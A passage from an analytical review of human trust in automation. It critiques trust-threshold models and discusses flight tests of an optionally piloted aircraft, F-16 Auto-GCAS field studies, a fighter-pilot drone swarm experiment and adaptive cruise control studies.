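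In cruise, the pilot underrates the autopilot but trusts it enough for an easy task. In gusts, the pilot judges the autopilot correctly and takes over because this landing requires more trust than the autopilot merits. The icy landing is the most dangerous case because the pilot sees no reason to intervene. A researcher who counted takeovers would find a problem only in the gusty landing, where the pilot's trust is accurate.

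The pilot sets the threshold θ, often without being able to state it, while a designer sets the band. A narrow band would make the system interrupt the pilot over small differences and perhaps use up what fighter aircraft researchers call a nuisance budget, the number of needless interventions that pilots will tolerate. The system could miss a serious mismatch if the band is wide.

### Aiming for sufficient trust

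Webb and Hunt propose that robots working with people in dangerous places, such as burning buildings, should aim for trust that is good enough for the task. They call this trust satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting a satisfactory option instead of searching for the best one. They argue that researchers have concentrated on repairing trust after a robot makes a mistake. Trust can also decline gradually without any single mistake, and a mission can become more demanding while trust stays the same.

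The framework starts before the mission, when the team learns how the robots make decisions and agrees on the conditions under which people will take more control. During the mission, the robots estimate trust from indirect signs such as movement, gaze and how often people override them, and compare it with what the next task requires. If trust is too low, the robots can repair or build it, or hand more control to a person so that the task requires less trust. If a robot is becoming a poor match for its task, they can lower trust by warning of its limits. After the mission, the team reviews whether these actions helped.

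Webb and Hunt tested one of the signs. They had 22 participants each search an area of about 200 square metres with two robots, and they deliberately interrupted communications. Changes in trust correlated with how closely the person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. One participant said afterwards, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." The sample is small, and the correlation does not show whether trust produced the matching movements or the reverse. The experiment also did not test whether a robot that acted on this sign would do better than one that repaired trust after each mistake.

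The satisficing test requires only that T be at least θ, so the icy landing would pass. Webb and Hunt avoid this by letting robots lower trust, but their approach then needs an estimate of how much trust the robot deserves, as IMPACTS-H does. Homeostasis has the opposite gap, because on the gusty landing trust is accurate and the comparator signals no correction, even though the pilot will not let the autopilot land.

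Satisficing could do harm in that landing, because a system that raised the pilot's trust from 0.80 to the required 0.90 would lead the pilot to rely on an autopilot that warrants only 0.80. It would be safer to change the task. The pilot might fly the last 200 feet by hand and use the autopilot only for the approach before that, for which 0.70 would be enough. Webb and Hunt regard such a handover as a normal way to keep the team working, but a researcher who counts interventions might record it as a failure of trust.

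They also think that no robot should be trusted enough to make certain decisions. Their example is a robot that has to choose between continuing to watch a building and helping a civilian escape. It should pass the decision to a person, however well it has performed so far.

A sensible system would probably combine the two approaches and never raise the operator's trust, T, above the trust the machine deserves, W. If W is at least the threshold θ and T is too low, the system can show the operator evidence of what the machine can do. If W is below θ, the system should leave accurate trust alone and give the operator more control or improve the machine.

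Neither approach checks whether the threshold is reasonable. A pilot who demands 99 percent reliability from an autopilot but lands safely by hand only 95 percent of the time may be taking over too often. In that case, showing the pilot his or her own record would help more than giving further information about the autopilot's.

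## Flight tests of an optionally piloted aircraft

Much of the evidence for trust thresholds comes from simulated plants, where a bad decision can't hurt the operator. Wang and colleagues looked for changes in trust and the threshold in real flights, often with a pilot on board. They used a Quad City Challenger 2, a small two-seater fitted with autonomy software from Ribbit, a Toronto company. Ribbit is developing the software to carry freight and food to hard-to-reach places.

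The software could taxi, take off, fly a route and land. On some flights, a safety pilot on board could disengage the software and fly with stick and rudder. On others, a remote pilot supervised from a ground control station and could take manual control. Flight test engineers could also follow the aircraft live from the ground.

From 2021 to 2023 the crews collected about 200 hours of data with the aircraft in motion. They flew in summer and winter, and in crosswinds up to the maximum the manufacturer had demonstrated for the aircraft. They flew every test in simulation first. The crews wanted to measure human pilots for comparison, model the aircraft's motion, tune the software, check it against its requirements and demonstrate it to outsiders; none of the tests was about trust.

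### Curves drawn after the flights

Three engineers and two pilots who had conducted the tests later reviewed cockpit video alongside the flight displays and graphs comparing the software's target path with the aircraft's actual path. They reported how much they had trusted the software at each point, and how much trust they had required, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (absolute). They based these ratings partly on the number and timing of disengagements, precautionary body language and the size of the software's errors.

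This method makes some of the results circular. A pilot who sees on the video that he switched the software off will naturally put the threshold above trust at that moment. The curves therefore can't test the rule that people intervene when the threshold exceeds trust, or show how closely trust followed the software's accuracy. The raters also knew how each flight had ended, which may have made a tense moment look safer than it felt.

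A curve contains more detail than the single end-of-experiment score that *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* criticises. But every point on these curves was recorded after the flight, whereas drivers in the simulator gave their ratings during pauses.

The cockpit video is better evidence because it recorded what pilots did at the time. Someone unfamiliar with the flights could use it to measure how far the pilot's hand was from the disengage switch, second by second. Wang and colleagues publish two photographs of hand positions but do not report these distances or how often pilots disengaged the software in each phase of flight.

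The 200 hours also describe the size of the archive, not the amount of trust data. The published curves cover one sample sequence each for taxi, take-off, cruise and landing. The paper does not explain how the researchers chose these sequences or how closely the five raters agreed. Five of the seven authors work for Ribbit, and the other two, Hou and Dunwoody, helped to develop the IMPACTS model that the paper applies. Their closeness to the project can help them interpret the data, but it also gives them an interest in favourable results for the aircraft and the model. The curves are best read as informed personal accounts of what flying with the software was like.

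### Taxi

The raters' account of a normal flight runs as follows.

| Phase | Trust | Threshold | What pilots did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Roughly level | Very low, but rises if the pilot becomes impatient | Kept their hands away from the switch, and sometimes taxied manually |
| Take-off | Falls if the nose drops suddenly | Rises steadily, then settles at a new level once the aircraft is safely in the climb | Held a hand over the switch |
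| Cruise | Grows slowly to a higher level | Stays below its take-off peak, though experience of other autopilots may raise it | Kept their hands away from the switch, but accepted larger test oscillations when flying themselves |
| Landing | Returns to its taxi level once the aircraft is off the runway | Rises fastest and highest, then returns to its taxi level | Held a hand over the switch |

Taxiing seemed to involve little risk or work, since the aircraft moved slowly along fixed taxiways and did nothing complicated. Crew members differed in how much risk they said they would tolerate, but the threshold was still very low. It makes sense that disposition would matter little here, because even a cautious pilot would have few reasons to intervene. It might matter more on a gusty landing, but Wang and colleagues do not compare the crew members there.

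Pilots nevertheless sometimes taxied by hand when the test was about something else. The software accelerated and braked more gently than they did. Wang and colleagues describe the pilots' faster style as "more anthropomorphic" and list anthropomorphism as the factor behind the pilots' reaction. Speed alone seems a simpler explanation, since a very cautious human driver would presumably have annoyed the pilots just as much.

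The engineers saw software performing as it should, while a pilot could find the same behaviour unsatisfactory. The two groups may still have agreed on the facts. Lee and See define trust in terms of whether an agent will help achieve an individual's goals, and the engineer wants the software to meet its specification, while the pilot wants to reach the runway.

The meaning of an engineer's threshold is less clear than that of a pilot's, which marks the point of taking manual control. The paper describes only pilots as taking control, so an engineer's threshold may only mark the point at which he or she would want somebody else to act.

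### Whether impatience belongs in the threshold

Wang and colleagues depict the pilot's trust during taxi as fairly stable. They show impatience raising the trust threshold until it exceeds trust, at which point the pilot takes over. This is an odd use of a trust threshold, as a small extension of the previous section's calculation shows.

The threshold there was a minimum chance of success, q − c/L, where q is the pilot's own chance of doing the task safely, c is the effort of doing it by hand and L is the loss from an accident. Now suppose that waiting for slow software costs the pilot d in lost time. The threshold becomes

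θ = q − (c − d) / L

In the earlier example, q was 0.95, c was 1, and the loss was 5 for a mishap while taxiing and 100 for an accident on landing.

| | Threshold in taxi | Threshold on landing |
|---|---|---|
| No impatience (d = 0) | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Some impatience (d = 0.5) | 0.85 | 0.945 |
| Strong impatience (d = 2) | 1.15 | 0.96 |

Impatience matters much more during taxi, because there is little danger to weigh against it. This fits the flight tests, in which pilots took over to save time on the ground. But a chance of success can't exceed 1, so with a threshold of 1.15 the pilot would taxi by hand even if certain that the software was safe.

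A faster taxi setting might immediately solve the problem for a pilot like this. Further proof that the software is safe would not help, because the pilot does not need to trust it more. A trust management system that responded with an apology or an explanation would probably irritate the pilot even more.

It would be better to record impatience separately. Lee and See's model could include it among the influences that act alongside trust. These include exploratory behaviour, in which people knowingly accept worse performance to learn how a system behaves. In a test campaign, a crew may leave badly performing software on to collect data, or switch off good software because they already have enough.

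One could also argue that impatience reflects lower trust. If the pilot wants to reach the runway quickly, slow software does not help much, however safe it is. Whether trust looks stable or low then depends on whether the researcher asks about taxiing safely or taxiing well, but Wang and colleagues use one curve for both.

### Take-off

The threshold rose steadily during the take-off roll. The crew felt the aircraft accelerate and vibrate, and they had more to do. They watched the speed, the centreline, the engine, the remaining runway and any debris on it, and listened to the radio, in case they had to abandon the take-off. Wind raised the threshold further by making the aircraft's behaviour less predictable.

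Just after lift-off, the software had to switch from the control laws for the take-off roll to those for a full-power climb. (Control laws are the rules that turn measurements of the aircraft's state into movements of its controls.) A sudden downward pitch at this point raised the pilots' stress and made them distrust the software, even if the movement was safe.

Lee and See offer two reasons why such a small event might matter. They regard trust as ultimately an emotional response, and think feelings influence a person's analysis more than analysis influences feelings. They also cite experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large but constant error. A pilot can't allow for a nose that drops without warning the way they could for an aircraft that always climbs a little too slowly.

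The pilots' reaction may also have been reasonable. The graphs show that the nose stopped dropping, but a pilot a few feet above the runway can't yet know whether it will.

During the take-off roll and initial climb, the test pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the higher threshold, which is plausible, but time pressure could produce the same behaviour. A pilot with his hand in his lap needs longer to take over, and close to the ground the delay could be fatal. He might therefore guard the switch on every take-off, even when he fully expects the software to do well. Lee and See also mention a suggestion that people who delegate to automation feel the final responsibility is theirs, whereas they may share it with a human colleague. The hovering hand is good evidence that the pilot thought he might need to take over quickly, but weaker evidence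 of how much he trusted the software.

Once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure, the threshold fell to a new level for flight. Height seems to have lowered the threshold mainly by making any mistake or failure easier to survive, since an engine can fail no matter who is flying.

The flight tests offered a way to examine the role of physical sensation, because a remote pilot does not feel the aircraft accelerate or pitch. Comparing remote and onboard take-offs would show whether the threshold rises less without these sensations, but Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison. A remote pilot is also in no personal danger, which could also explain a smaller rise. Repeating the comparison in simulators with and without motion would help separate the two explanations.

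### Cruise and the test oscillations

Cruise was the longest phase of flight and had the most stable conditions, so it was the best phase for observing slow changes in trust. Wang and colleagues report that the software always gave a smoother ride and followed the flight path more precisely than the test pilot did. The crew's trust grew gradually as they kept seeing this. The paper gives no figures for the comparison, and Ribbit treats some details of its technology as proprietary.

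The crew's experience of ordinary autopilots probably raised their trust in the new software before they used it. This is consistent with a study by Riley (1996), cited by Lee and See, in which pilots used to automation trusted and relied on it more than students did. Wang and colleagues think the same experience may also have raised the crew's expectations, and with them the threshold.

High expectations could instead make trust fall further after a mistake. Lee and See describe evidence that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when it turns out not to be. A higher threshold should make a pilot quicker to intervene from the first flight, before anything has gone wrong. If expectations act on trust, the pilot should behave normally at first and then overreact to an error. The sample curve for cruise shows a period of good performance, so we can't use it to tell which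 explanation is right.

Frequency sweeps were an exception to the general pattern. In these tests, the pilot or the software made the aircraft oscillate at a range of frequencies so that the crews could work out how stable it was. Test pilots accepted larger and faster oscillations when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew that the software could control the aircraft more precisely.

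Wang and colleagues suggest that the physical stress and the pilots' sense of control lowered trust in the software. They add that textbooks on this kind of flight testing describe the same preference, so it is probably not limited to these two pilots.

The pilots may have been more confident in themselves. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did, because the experimenters had based it on the participants' own behaviour. If self-confidence sets the threshold for relying on automation, as Lee and Moray proposed, a pilot could prefer to fly the sweeps manually even if their trust in the software had not fallen.

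The preference may also be consistent with the facts. The software usually has fine control, but a pilot in a violent oscillation may worry about a rare fault. A pilot who is already flying can stop the motion at once, whereas a supervising pilot has to notice that something is wrong, disengage the software and then recover, with less time for all three when the oscillation is larger. Wang and colleagues say that the software would stay within the aircraft's limits "with proper planning", so the pilot also has to trust the planning.

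The aircraft's two seats would allow an experiment in which a test pilot sits through sweeps flown by the software, by a second pilot and by himself, and says each time when he wants the oscillations to stop growing. If his limit was lower for both the software and the second pilot than for himself, the problem would be giving up control; if it was lower only for the software, the problem would be something about the software. This limit would also measure reliance on a scale, rather than as simply on or off.

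### Landing

The threshold rose faster on landing than on take-off and reached its highest level of the flight. A landing aircraft has to lose energy, which is generally harder than gaining it with engine power, and it moves about more as it follows a precise path to the ground. In the flare, the last moments before touchdown, the software cut engine power, which let the aircraft settle gently but left one fewer way to control it.

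If the aircraft was stable on its approach, it was unlikely to hit the runway hard or to balloon (float back up) in the flare, so the pilot could judge much of the landing before it happened. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the threshold was lower after a stable approach than after an unstable one, but their account implies that it should have been.

After the aircraft left the runway, both trust and the threshold moved back towards their taxi levels. The fall in the threshold is easy to understand, but the change in trust is more puzzling. If trust grew during cruise because the crew had seen the software perform well, they still had that evidence after landing. In Guo and Yang's Beta model, for example, an hour of good performance would still count towards trust in the software on the ground.

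The likely explanation is that the curve combines trust in different functions. The crew could trust the software to different degrees to fly level, land and taxi, which Lee and See call functional specificity. When the task changes, the curve jumps from trust in one function to trust in another, so a jump doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. An equation for these flights would therefore need a separate level of trust for each function and a rule for how much experience of one function affects trust in the others. A perfect cruise might raise a pilot's trust in the software's landings a little, but surely less than a perfect landing would.

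### The episodes under three frameworks

Wang and colleagues use performance, process and purpose to examine perceived differences between human and machine performance. They use dispositional, situational and learned trust to distinguish what the crew brought to a flight, what was happening during it, and what they had learned. They use IMPACTS-H to plot trust against a threshold. They do not analyze each episode under all three models. The comparison below goes further and is an interpretation.

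| Episode | Performance, process, purpose | Dispositional, situational, learned | Trust and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot taxis by hand | The software is slower than the pilot wants (performance) | The pilot is in a hurry to start the real test (situational) | The threshold rises above stable trust |
| Nose drops after lift-off | The aircraft moves unexpectedly (performance), and the pilot doubts the change of control laws (process) | The ground is close (situational), and the pilot has new evidence about the software (learned) | Trust falls while the threshold is already high |
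| Pilot limits the software's oscillations | The software's finer control should count in its favour (performance) | The motion is stressful and the pilot feels less in control (situational) | Trust falls, or the pilot's self-confidence sets a high threshold |

The frameworks are useful for different practical questions about the nose drop. If the pilot doubts the change of control laws, an engineer could explain the change before the next flight or make it smoother. If the reaction is purely situational, it should fade once the aircraft is high enough, and trust should be back to its earlier level by the next take-off. If the pilot has learned to expect the drop, trust should start lower on the next take-off. The threshold explains why the pilot might take over after this movement but ignore an equally large one in cruise. A record of trust on successive take-offs would have been the most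 useful evidence, but the published curve covers only one.

In the oscillation tests, the pilots preferred the less precise controller, which is hard to explain with performance as a basis of trust. Self-confidence and physical stress explain the choice better, and neither is one of the three bases.

Wang and colleagues also use "process" and "purpose" loosely. They list the "process" and "purpose" of landing among the reasons it demanded better performance. Lee and See use both words to describe the automation, but in the flight paper they seem to refer to the steps and aim of landing itself. Those are features of the task, and task difficulty would be situational in Hoff and Bashir's model.

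The change of control laws after lift-off is a much better example of process, since it concerns how the software works. The gentle taxiing may be the best example of purpose. A pilot who remembered that Ribbit meant the aircraft to carry freight might have considered slow acceleration and braking suitable and still preferred to taxi by hand. The paper does not report whether the pilots thought this way. It also compares the software with the pilot under performance, whereas Lee and See treat the operator's confidence in manual control as a separate attitude.

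The flights did not test IMPACTS-H as a system for managing trust. The comparator in Hou's design needs an estimate of how much trust the software deserved, and the flight curves do not include one. Ribbit considered the seven IMPACTS requirements when it developed the software, but the crews had no version built without them to compare it with.

The claim that the flights displayed the "homeostatic nature of trust" is therefore hard to accept. Wang and colleagues base it partly on trust and thresholds settling at a new level in each phase, but homeostasis keeps a quantity near its target, as the body keeps its temperature steady when the weather changes. IMPACTS-H does allow the target to move with the machine's condition. In that case, the researcher has to show that the machine's condition warranted a different level of trust in each phase and that the crew's trust moved to match it.

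### What the flights could predict

Wang and colleagues conclude that factor-based models help to interpret what the crews did but are "insufficient for generating detailed, quantitative predictions" of trust. They are right, but more because the models contain no numbers than because of the flight results. They did not fit an equation to their curves, so the study does not show that a dynamic model would have done better.

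Most of the changes they describe do not require a model with memory. The threshold rose and fell with danger and workload, which a list of factors can predict if the next phase of flight is known. Memory helps explain the gradual growth of trust in cruise and the effect of earlier experience with autopilots. It would have mattered more after a serious failure, but the analysis covers normal operations. The paper mentions rejected take-offs, go-arounds and precautionary landings only as special cases that abnormal conditions may trigger. The flights therefore provide almost no evidence about how far trust falls after a major fault or how long it takes to recover.

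The archive could also have shown how trust changed over three years, but any change would be hard to interpret because the engineers were tuning the software throughout. A crew that trusted it more in 2023 may have learned more about it or been flying with a better version.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future studies define numerical measures of trust, develop dynamic models and test both with specific, repeatable manoeuvres. They also plan follow-on studies to evaluate trust, but none seems to have appeared by October 2026. Such a study could avoid much of the hindsight problem without distracting anyone in the aircraft at 200 feet. Engineers on the ground could rate their trust continuously during an approach, and the pilot could give a rating by radio before each approach and again after climbing away.

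## Longer field studies of fighter pilots and drivers

The curves from the optionally piloted aircraft each cover one stretch of flight, so they can't show how trust changes over months of use. Researchers have followed F-16 pilots from the flight tests of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) to its first years in ordinary squadrons. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, Auto-GCAS takes control, flies the aircraft clear and gives control back to the pilot.

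Here the pilot flies and the machine steps in, which reverses the roles in most of the earlier examples. Pilots still choose whether to rely on the system, because they can turn it off.

### How Auto-GCAS works

Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe how the system works in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its flight path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

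Development began in 1984. Warning systems already existed, but a warning can't help a pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn or can't tell which way is up. The systems also gave so many needless warnings that some pilots turned them off. An analysis for the US Defense Department in 2005 and 2006 found that fighters were flying into the ground as often as before, despite the warning systems.

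The designers of Auto-GCAS ranked three requirements. The system must first do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, then not impede the mission, and finally avoid collisions. Ranking collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots would soon turn off a system that got in the way, and it could not prevent collisions while off.

### The nuisance budget

In 1997, the developers ran flight tests to find out how early an automatic pull-up could begin before pilots considered it a nuisance. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached their own limit. They then rated how anxious they had felt at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to.

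There is also a last moment at which the aircraft's hardest possible recovery would just clear the ground. The tests showed that pilots would accept a recovery that began up to about 1.5 seconds before this moment, an interval called the nuisance budget.

Time is a better measure of nuisance than height above the ground, which earlier work used, because a faster aircraft needs more room. An F-16 flying at 900 kilometres per hour covers 375 metres in 1.5 seconds. A single time value is still an approximation, since pilots leave a larger margin in turbulence or poor visibility.

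The engineers used the 1.5 seconds as an allowance for error. The map, the sensors and the predicted recovery are all slightly inaccurate, so the system has to pull up early enough to allow for these errors. If they require it to pull up one second early, it can do so without annoying anyone. If they require two seconds, the engineers would have to accept some nuisance or some risk of a crash, or improve the map.

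The pilots in these tests found their limits while flying by hand, so their opinion of the automatic recovery could not directly affect the result. The budget is therefore a threshold that researchers can measure independently of trust, unlike one inferred from takeovers.

The budget also supports the testable prediction that pilots will accept automatic recoveries inside the 1.5 seconds and object to earlier ones. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report some support for the first half in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, where test pilots said that Auto-GCAS does not activate sooner than they would pull up themselves.

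However, the budget is a number of seconds and does not show how reliable Auto-GCAS has to be before a pilot leaves it on, so it is not a trust threshold in the earlier sense. A pilot could find the timing of every activation perfect and still doubt that the system would work when needed. The tests also used alert pilots who were flying at the ground on purpose, and a squadron pilot in the middle of an attack might have a different limit. A single figure will also suit some pilots better than others.

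### What the test pilots trusted

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots. Koltai and colleagues, who evidently studied the same group, add that all had flown with Auto-GCAS and had worked with it for a median of 2.5 years. Four sources of trust stood out. The last column is an interpretation of each in Lee and See's terms.

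| Source of trust | What the pilots valued | Closest basis |
|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | The system does not pull up before they would | Performance |
| Reliability | They had seen it work in tests | Performance |
| Chevrons | Two arrows on the head-up display move together as a pull-up approaches | Process |
| Familiar manoeuvre | The wings-level, 5 g pull matches their own training | Process |

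Lyons and colleagues call avoiding false alarms the primary driver of trust. This partly supports factor-based models, which predicted that false alarms would lower trust and that reliability would raise it. The models did not predict which would matter more, and 15 interviews can't establish a ranking either.

A simple calculation suggests why false alarms might come first. Let k be the pilot's estimate of the chance of flying into the ground on one flight, s the chance that the system would prevent it, and L the loss from a crash. Let m be the expected number of needless activations per flight, each costing N. The pilot should leave the system on while

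k s L ≥ m N

Suppose that k is 1 in 100,000, s is 0.98 and a crash is as bad as 10,000 needless activations. The pilot should then tolerate about one needless activation in ten flights. If s were only 0.90, the tolerable rate would fall only slightly, to one in 11. But if the pilot thinks a crash is ten times less likely, it falls to about one in 100.

Fighter pilots tend to think they are unlikely to crash. Koltai et al. found that pilots often described Auto-GCAS as good for their colleagues without mentioning their own safety. One said that "a pilot does not go out thinking he is going to crash". Yet nearly every pilot mentioned a colleague who had died in this kind of accident. Self-confidence could therefore lead to disuse even if a pilot's trust in the system were high.

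The pilots said they trusted Auto-GCAS more, even before flying with it, because they thought well of the people who developed it. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, this is initial learned trust. In Lee and See's terms, it is based largely on purpose, since the pilots were trusting the designers. The pilots also said they would be more likely to believe a presentation about a new technology from a fellow pilot than from a manager or an engineer.

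Information from other people could lower trust too. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS did not work, although none of the crashed aircraft the gossip referred to had it installed. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with a different system.

Eleven pilots marked their initial and final trust on a graph against the system's perceived capability, with a diagonal line showing where trust equalled capability. Most began below the line and moved towards it with experience, but stayed slightly under it. They described this remaining caution as healthy scepticism, which is part of their training. The engineers in Niedober and colleagues' study likewise said they withheld trust until they had test data.

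The graph is consistent with experience improving calibration but can't establish it, because the pilots supplied both values themselves. A pilot who overrates the system and trusts it accordingly would still fall exactly on the line. The pilots also marked their initial trust from memory, sometimes years later. Two points do not show whether trust rose steadily or jumped after the first good recovery, so they would fit any dynamic model in which success raises trust.

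The choice of participants probably made the results look better. They had helped to develop or test the system, and Koltai and colleagues warn that this may have biased them in its favour. When asked how much automation pilots would accept, 64 percent chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. The pilots with the least exposure to Auto-GCAS gave the lowest answers. Experience with the system may have made pilots more willing to accept automation, or the pilots who liked the system may have stayed with the project.

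### From test pilots to squadrons

Auto-GCAS reached operational squadrons in 2014. According to Air University's *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust*, Lyons said pilots initially "did not really like" a system that takes full control of their aircraft. His group then surveyed and interviewed operational pilots for more than a year. Slides for a 2021 National Academies workshop list 142 surveys and 168 interviews in the first year, and 100 surveys and 131 interviews in the second.

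*Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) draws on the first survey. It identifies human, learned and situational factors associated with trust, which correspond fairly closely to Hoff and Bashir's three layers. But only 17 of the 142 pilots, about 12 percent, had experienced an activation, so the rest were judging the system without having felt it take over.

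This is a problem for models that update trust after each success or failure, because most flights involve neither. An uneventful flight shows that Auto-GCAS does not interfere, but provides almost no evidence of whether it would prevent a crash.

| Event | Evidence that it will not interfere | Evidence that it will prevent a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Low flight without an activation | Favourable | Almost none |
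| Needless activation | Unfavourable | Some, since the manoeuvre worked |
| Activation that prevents a crash | Favourable | Strong |
| A colleague's account of being saved | Little | Favourable, if the pilot believes it |
| Crash despite a working system | None | Strongly unfavourable |

Guo and Yang's Beta model produces very different trust values depending on what counts as a success. Suppose a pilot starts with α at 8 and β at 2, so trust is 0.80, and each success adds 1 to α. If every uneventful flight counts, trust reaches 0.98 after 100 such flights. If only activations count, trust is still 0.80, because there were none. The 0.98 may be right for trust that the system will not interfere, and the 0.80 for trust that it will save the pilot. An equation for Auto-GCAS would need to represent these two kinds of trust separately.

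### Saves, stories and faulty hardware

Pilots without direct experience can still learn from the experience of others. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that Auto-GCAS was credited with saving its first F-16 in February 2015, over Syria. The survey followed in April. Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a later case in which a trainee lost consciousness from g-forces and the system pulled the aircraft up. The trainee later met the test pilots and engineers who had worked on the system.

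*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of interviews. Pilots generally received the system well. Their trust developed through healthy scepticism, reliable performance (including lives saved), and a tendency to attribute faults to hardware problems.

Attributing a fault to hardware fits the idea that trust is more robust when it has several bases. A pilot who blames a problem on a faulty component can still trust the algorithm, and a repair should restore trust in the whole system. A simple count of successes and failures would not reflect this, because it gives every failure the same weight.

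The explanation may still overrate the system. If the same component keeps failing, the pilot has less protection even if the algorithm is sound. Ho and colleagues concluded that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, but that conclusion needs a separate measure of how well the whole system worked, including its hardware.

Reported saves need similar caution because a save makes a more vivid story than a flight on which the system was unavailable. Pilots whom the system failed to save may also be unable to describe what happened. Saves are therefore good evidence that Auto-GCAS can prevent a crash but poor evidence of how often it does. Ho and colleagues unexpectedly heard that activations did not harm pilots' reputations. If pilots had been embarrassed by activations, they might have kept quiet, and their squadrons would have had fewer stories to learn from.

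According to the workshop slides, direct experience was growing and the activation rate was about 34 percent. If this is the share of pilots who had experienced an activation, it had almost tripled since the first survey. The slides also describe the system's perceived benefits as "universal" and a large boost to trust. Pilots still had a nuisance problem, but a fix was coming. They could understand and predict the nuisance behaviour and had some control over it, which may have made it easier to tolerate.

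Pilots could also trigger a recovery with a related function, the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which let them experience the manoeuvre without coming close to a crash. The slides list use of this function as a source of trust in Auto-GCAS. Lee and See's loop predicts this benefit. A proper test would compare squadrons that practised with the function with squadrons that did not.

Videos may have a similar effect. After later interviews about a system to prevent mid-air collisions, an expert showed pilots a recording of a successful close pass. The interviewers thought trust rose almost immediately, but they did not measure the change. A video of one success could just as easily produce overtrust.

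These studies give the direction of change and pilots' reasons for it, but not a rate of change that could be used in a model. Unless the same pilots answered in both years, average trust may have risen only because newer pilots were more trusting. Some of the test pilots expected the generation that grew up with video games to be more trusting.

### When trust changes how people fly

Pilots can rely on Auto-GCAS both by leaving it on and by flying closer to the ground. Its designers didn't want it to change how pilots fly, but three of the 15 test pilots thought it would, and one said he had been more comfortable flying lower with it.

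The chevrons were the main concern. They warn of a pull-up and let the pilot recover first, but they also show how much room is left. Test pilots who worked on development typically wanted them off by default, while those who tested the system for operational use wanted them on. Ho and colleagues then found that the display could change how operational pilots flew. According to the workshop slides, pilots had incorporated the chevrons into strafing (diving to fire at a target on the ground).

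This is not necessarily misuse, since a pilot might use the chevrons to pull out of a dive earlier. Koltai and colleagues propose a simulator experiment that would give the chevrons to only some pilots and compare how low each group flies. The experiment should also record how often each group comes within the 1.5 seconds, because a pilot can fly lower and still keep a safe margin.

Factor-based models list transparency as a cause of trust, but that alone does not predict that pilots will use the extra information to take more risk. The threshold rule better explains why they might. If a pilot believes that Auto-GCAS will prevent a crash, the expected loss from flying low is smaller, so the pilot may accept a lower height. Parasuraman and Riley call such reliance misuse if it goes too far. None of these accounts predicts how much lower the pilot will fly.

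A survey can easily miss this kind of reliance. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analyses a survey of 142 F-16 pilots and finds that perceived usefulness was strongly related to use of Auto-GCAS. This result looks more encouraging than that of the Army study, in which trust did not predict use, but usefulness is a different belief from trust, and leaving a safety system on is little trouble when it rarely acts. Measurements of how high the pilots flew above the ground might have led to a different conclusion.

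Pilots' concerns may also depend on how much discretion a system has. Interviewers asked 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots about the biggest barriers to trusting two future systems. For automatic avoidance of mid-air collisions, the main concerns were reliability and interference, much as they had been for Auto-GCAS. For an uncrewed wingman, pilots also worried about extra workload and the lack of a human to make decisions. Good performance may be enough for pilots to trust a system with a single task, but process and purpose may matter more when the system has to choose what to do.

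### One unreliable drone among four

A pilot with several uncrewed wingmen also has to decide whether a fault in one is evidence about the others. Some laboratory studies have found a pull-down effect, in which one unreliable component lowers trust in the rest. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that Lyons and four colleagues tested for this effect in an experiment with 13 current and retired fighter pilots.

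Each pilot flew six missions in an immersive cockpit simulator. They watched four drones for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone to attack a ground target. In four of the missions, one drone was unreliable. This did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other drones, but it did increase workload. Pilots who trusted the drones more reported less workload. Giving the drones different names and supposed capabilities made no detectable difference.

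Lee and See's functional specificity predicts this result. The equations for trust predict it only if the modeller assumes that a person keeps a separate record for each drone. Suppose each drone in the Beta model starts with α at 8 and β at 2, and a failure adds 3 to β. If the pilot keeps one record for the whole group, trust in all four drones falls from 0.80 to 0.62. If the pilot keeps four records, only trust in the faulty drone falls, which better matches the experiment.

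The study is only weak evidence against a pull-down effect, because 13 people are too few to rule out a modest one. Lyons says the result needs replication. The pilots may have judged each drone separately because of their experience, but the study had no novices to compare them with. Their instructions may also explain the result, since anyone who has to look for the faulty drone will judge the drones one at a time.

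Pilots are sometimes right to let distrust of one drone spread to the others. If four drones run the same software and one misreads a target, the other three may well do the same. A harder test of calibration would include some missions in which one drone has a damaged sensor and others in which all four share a software fault. Well-calibrated pilots should lose trust in only the damaged drone in the first case and in all four in the second.

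### Weeks and months on the road

Drivers can gain experience with automation much faster than F-16 pilots can with Auto-GCAS, because drivers use theirs for most of a journey. For *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car in front. Each drove a car with ACC on real roads ten times over two months.

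Trust rose quickly at first, then more slowly, and levelled off at a fairly high value after the fifth drive. By then, the drivers had covered 185 kilometres in about three and a half hours. Trust did not decline over the remaining drives.

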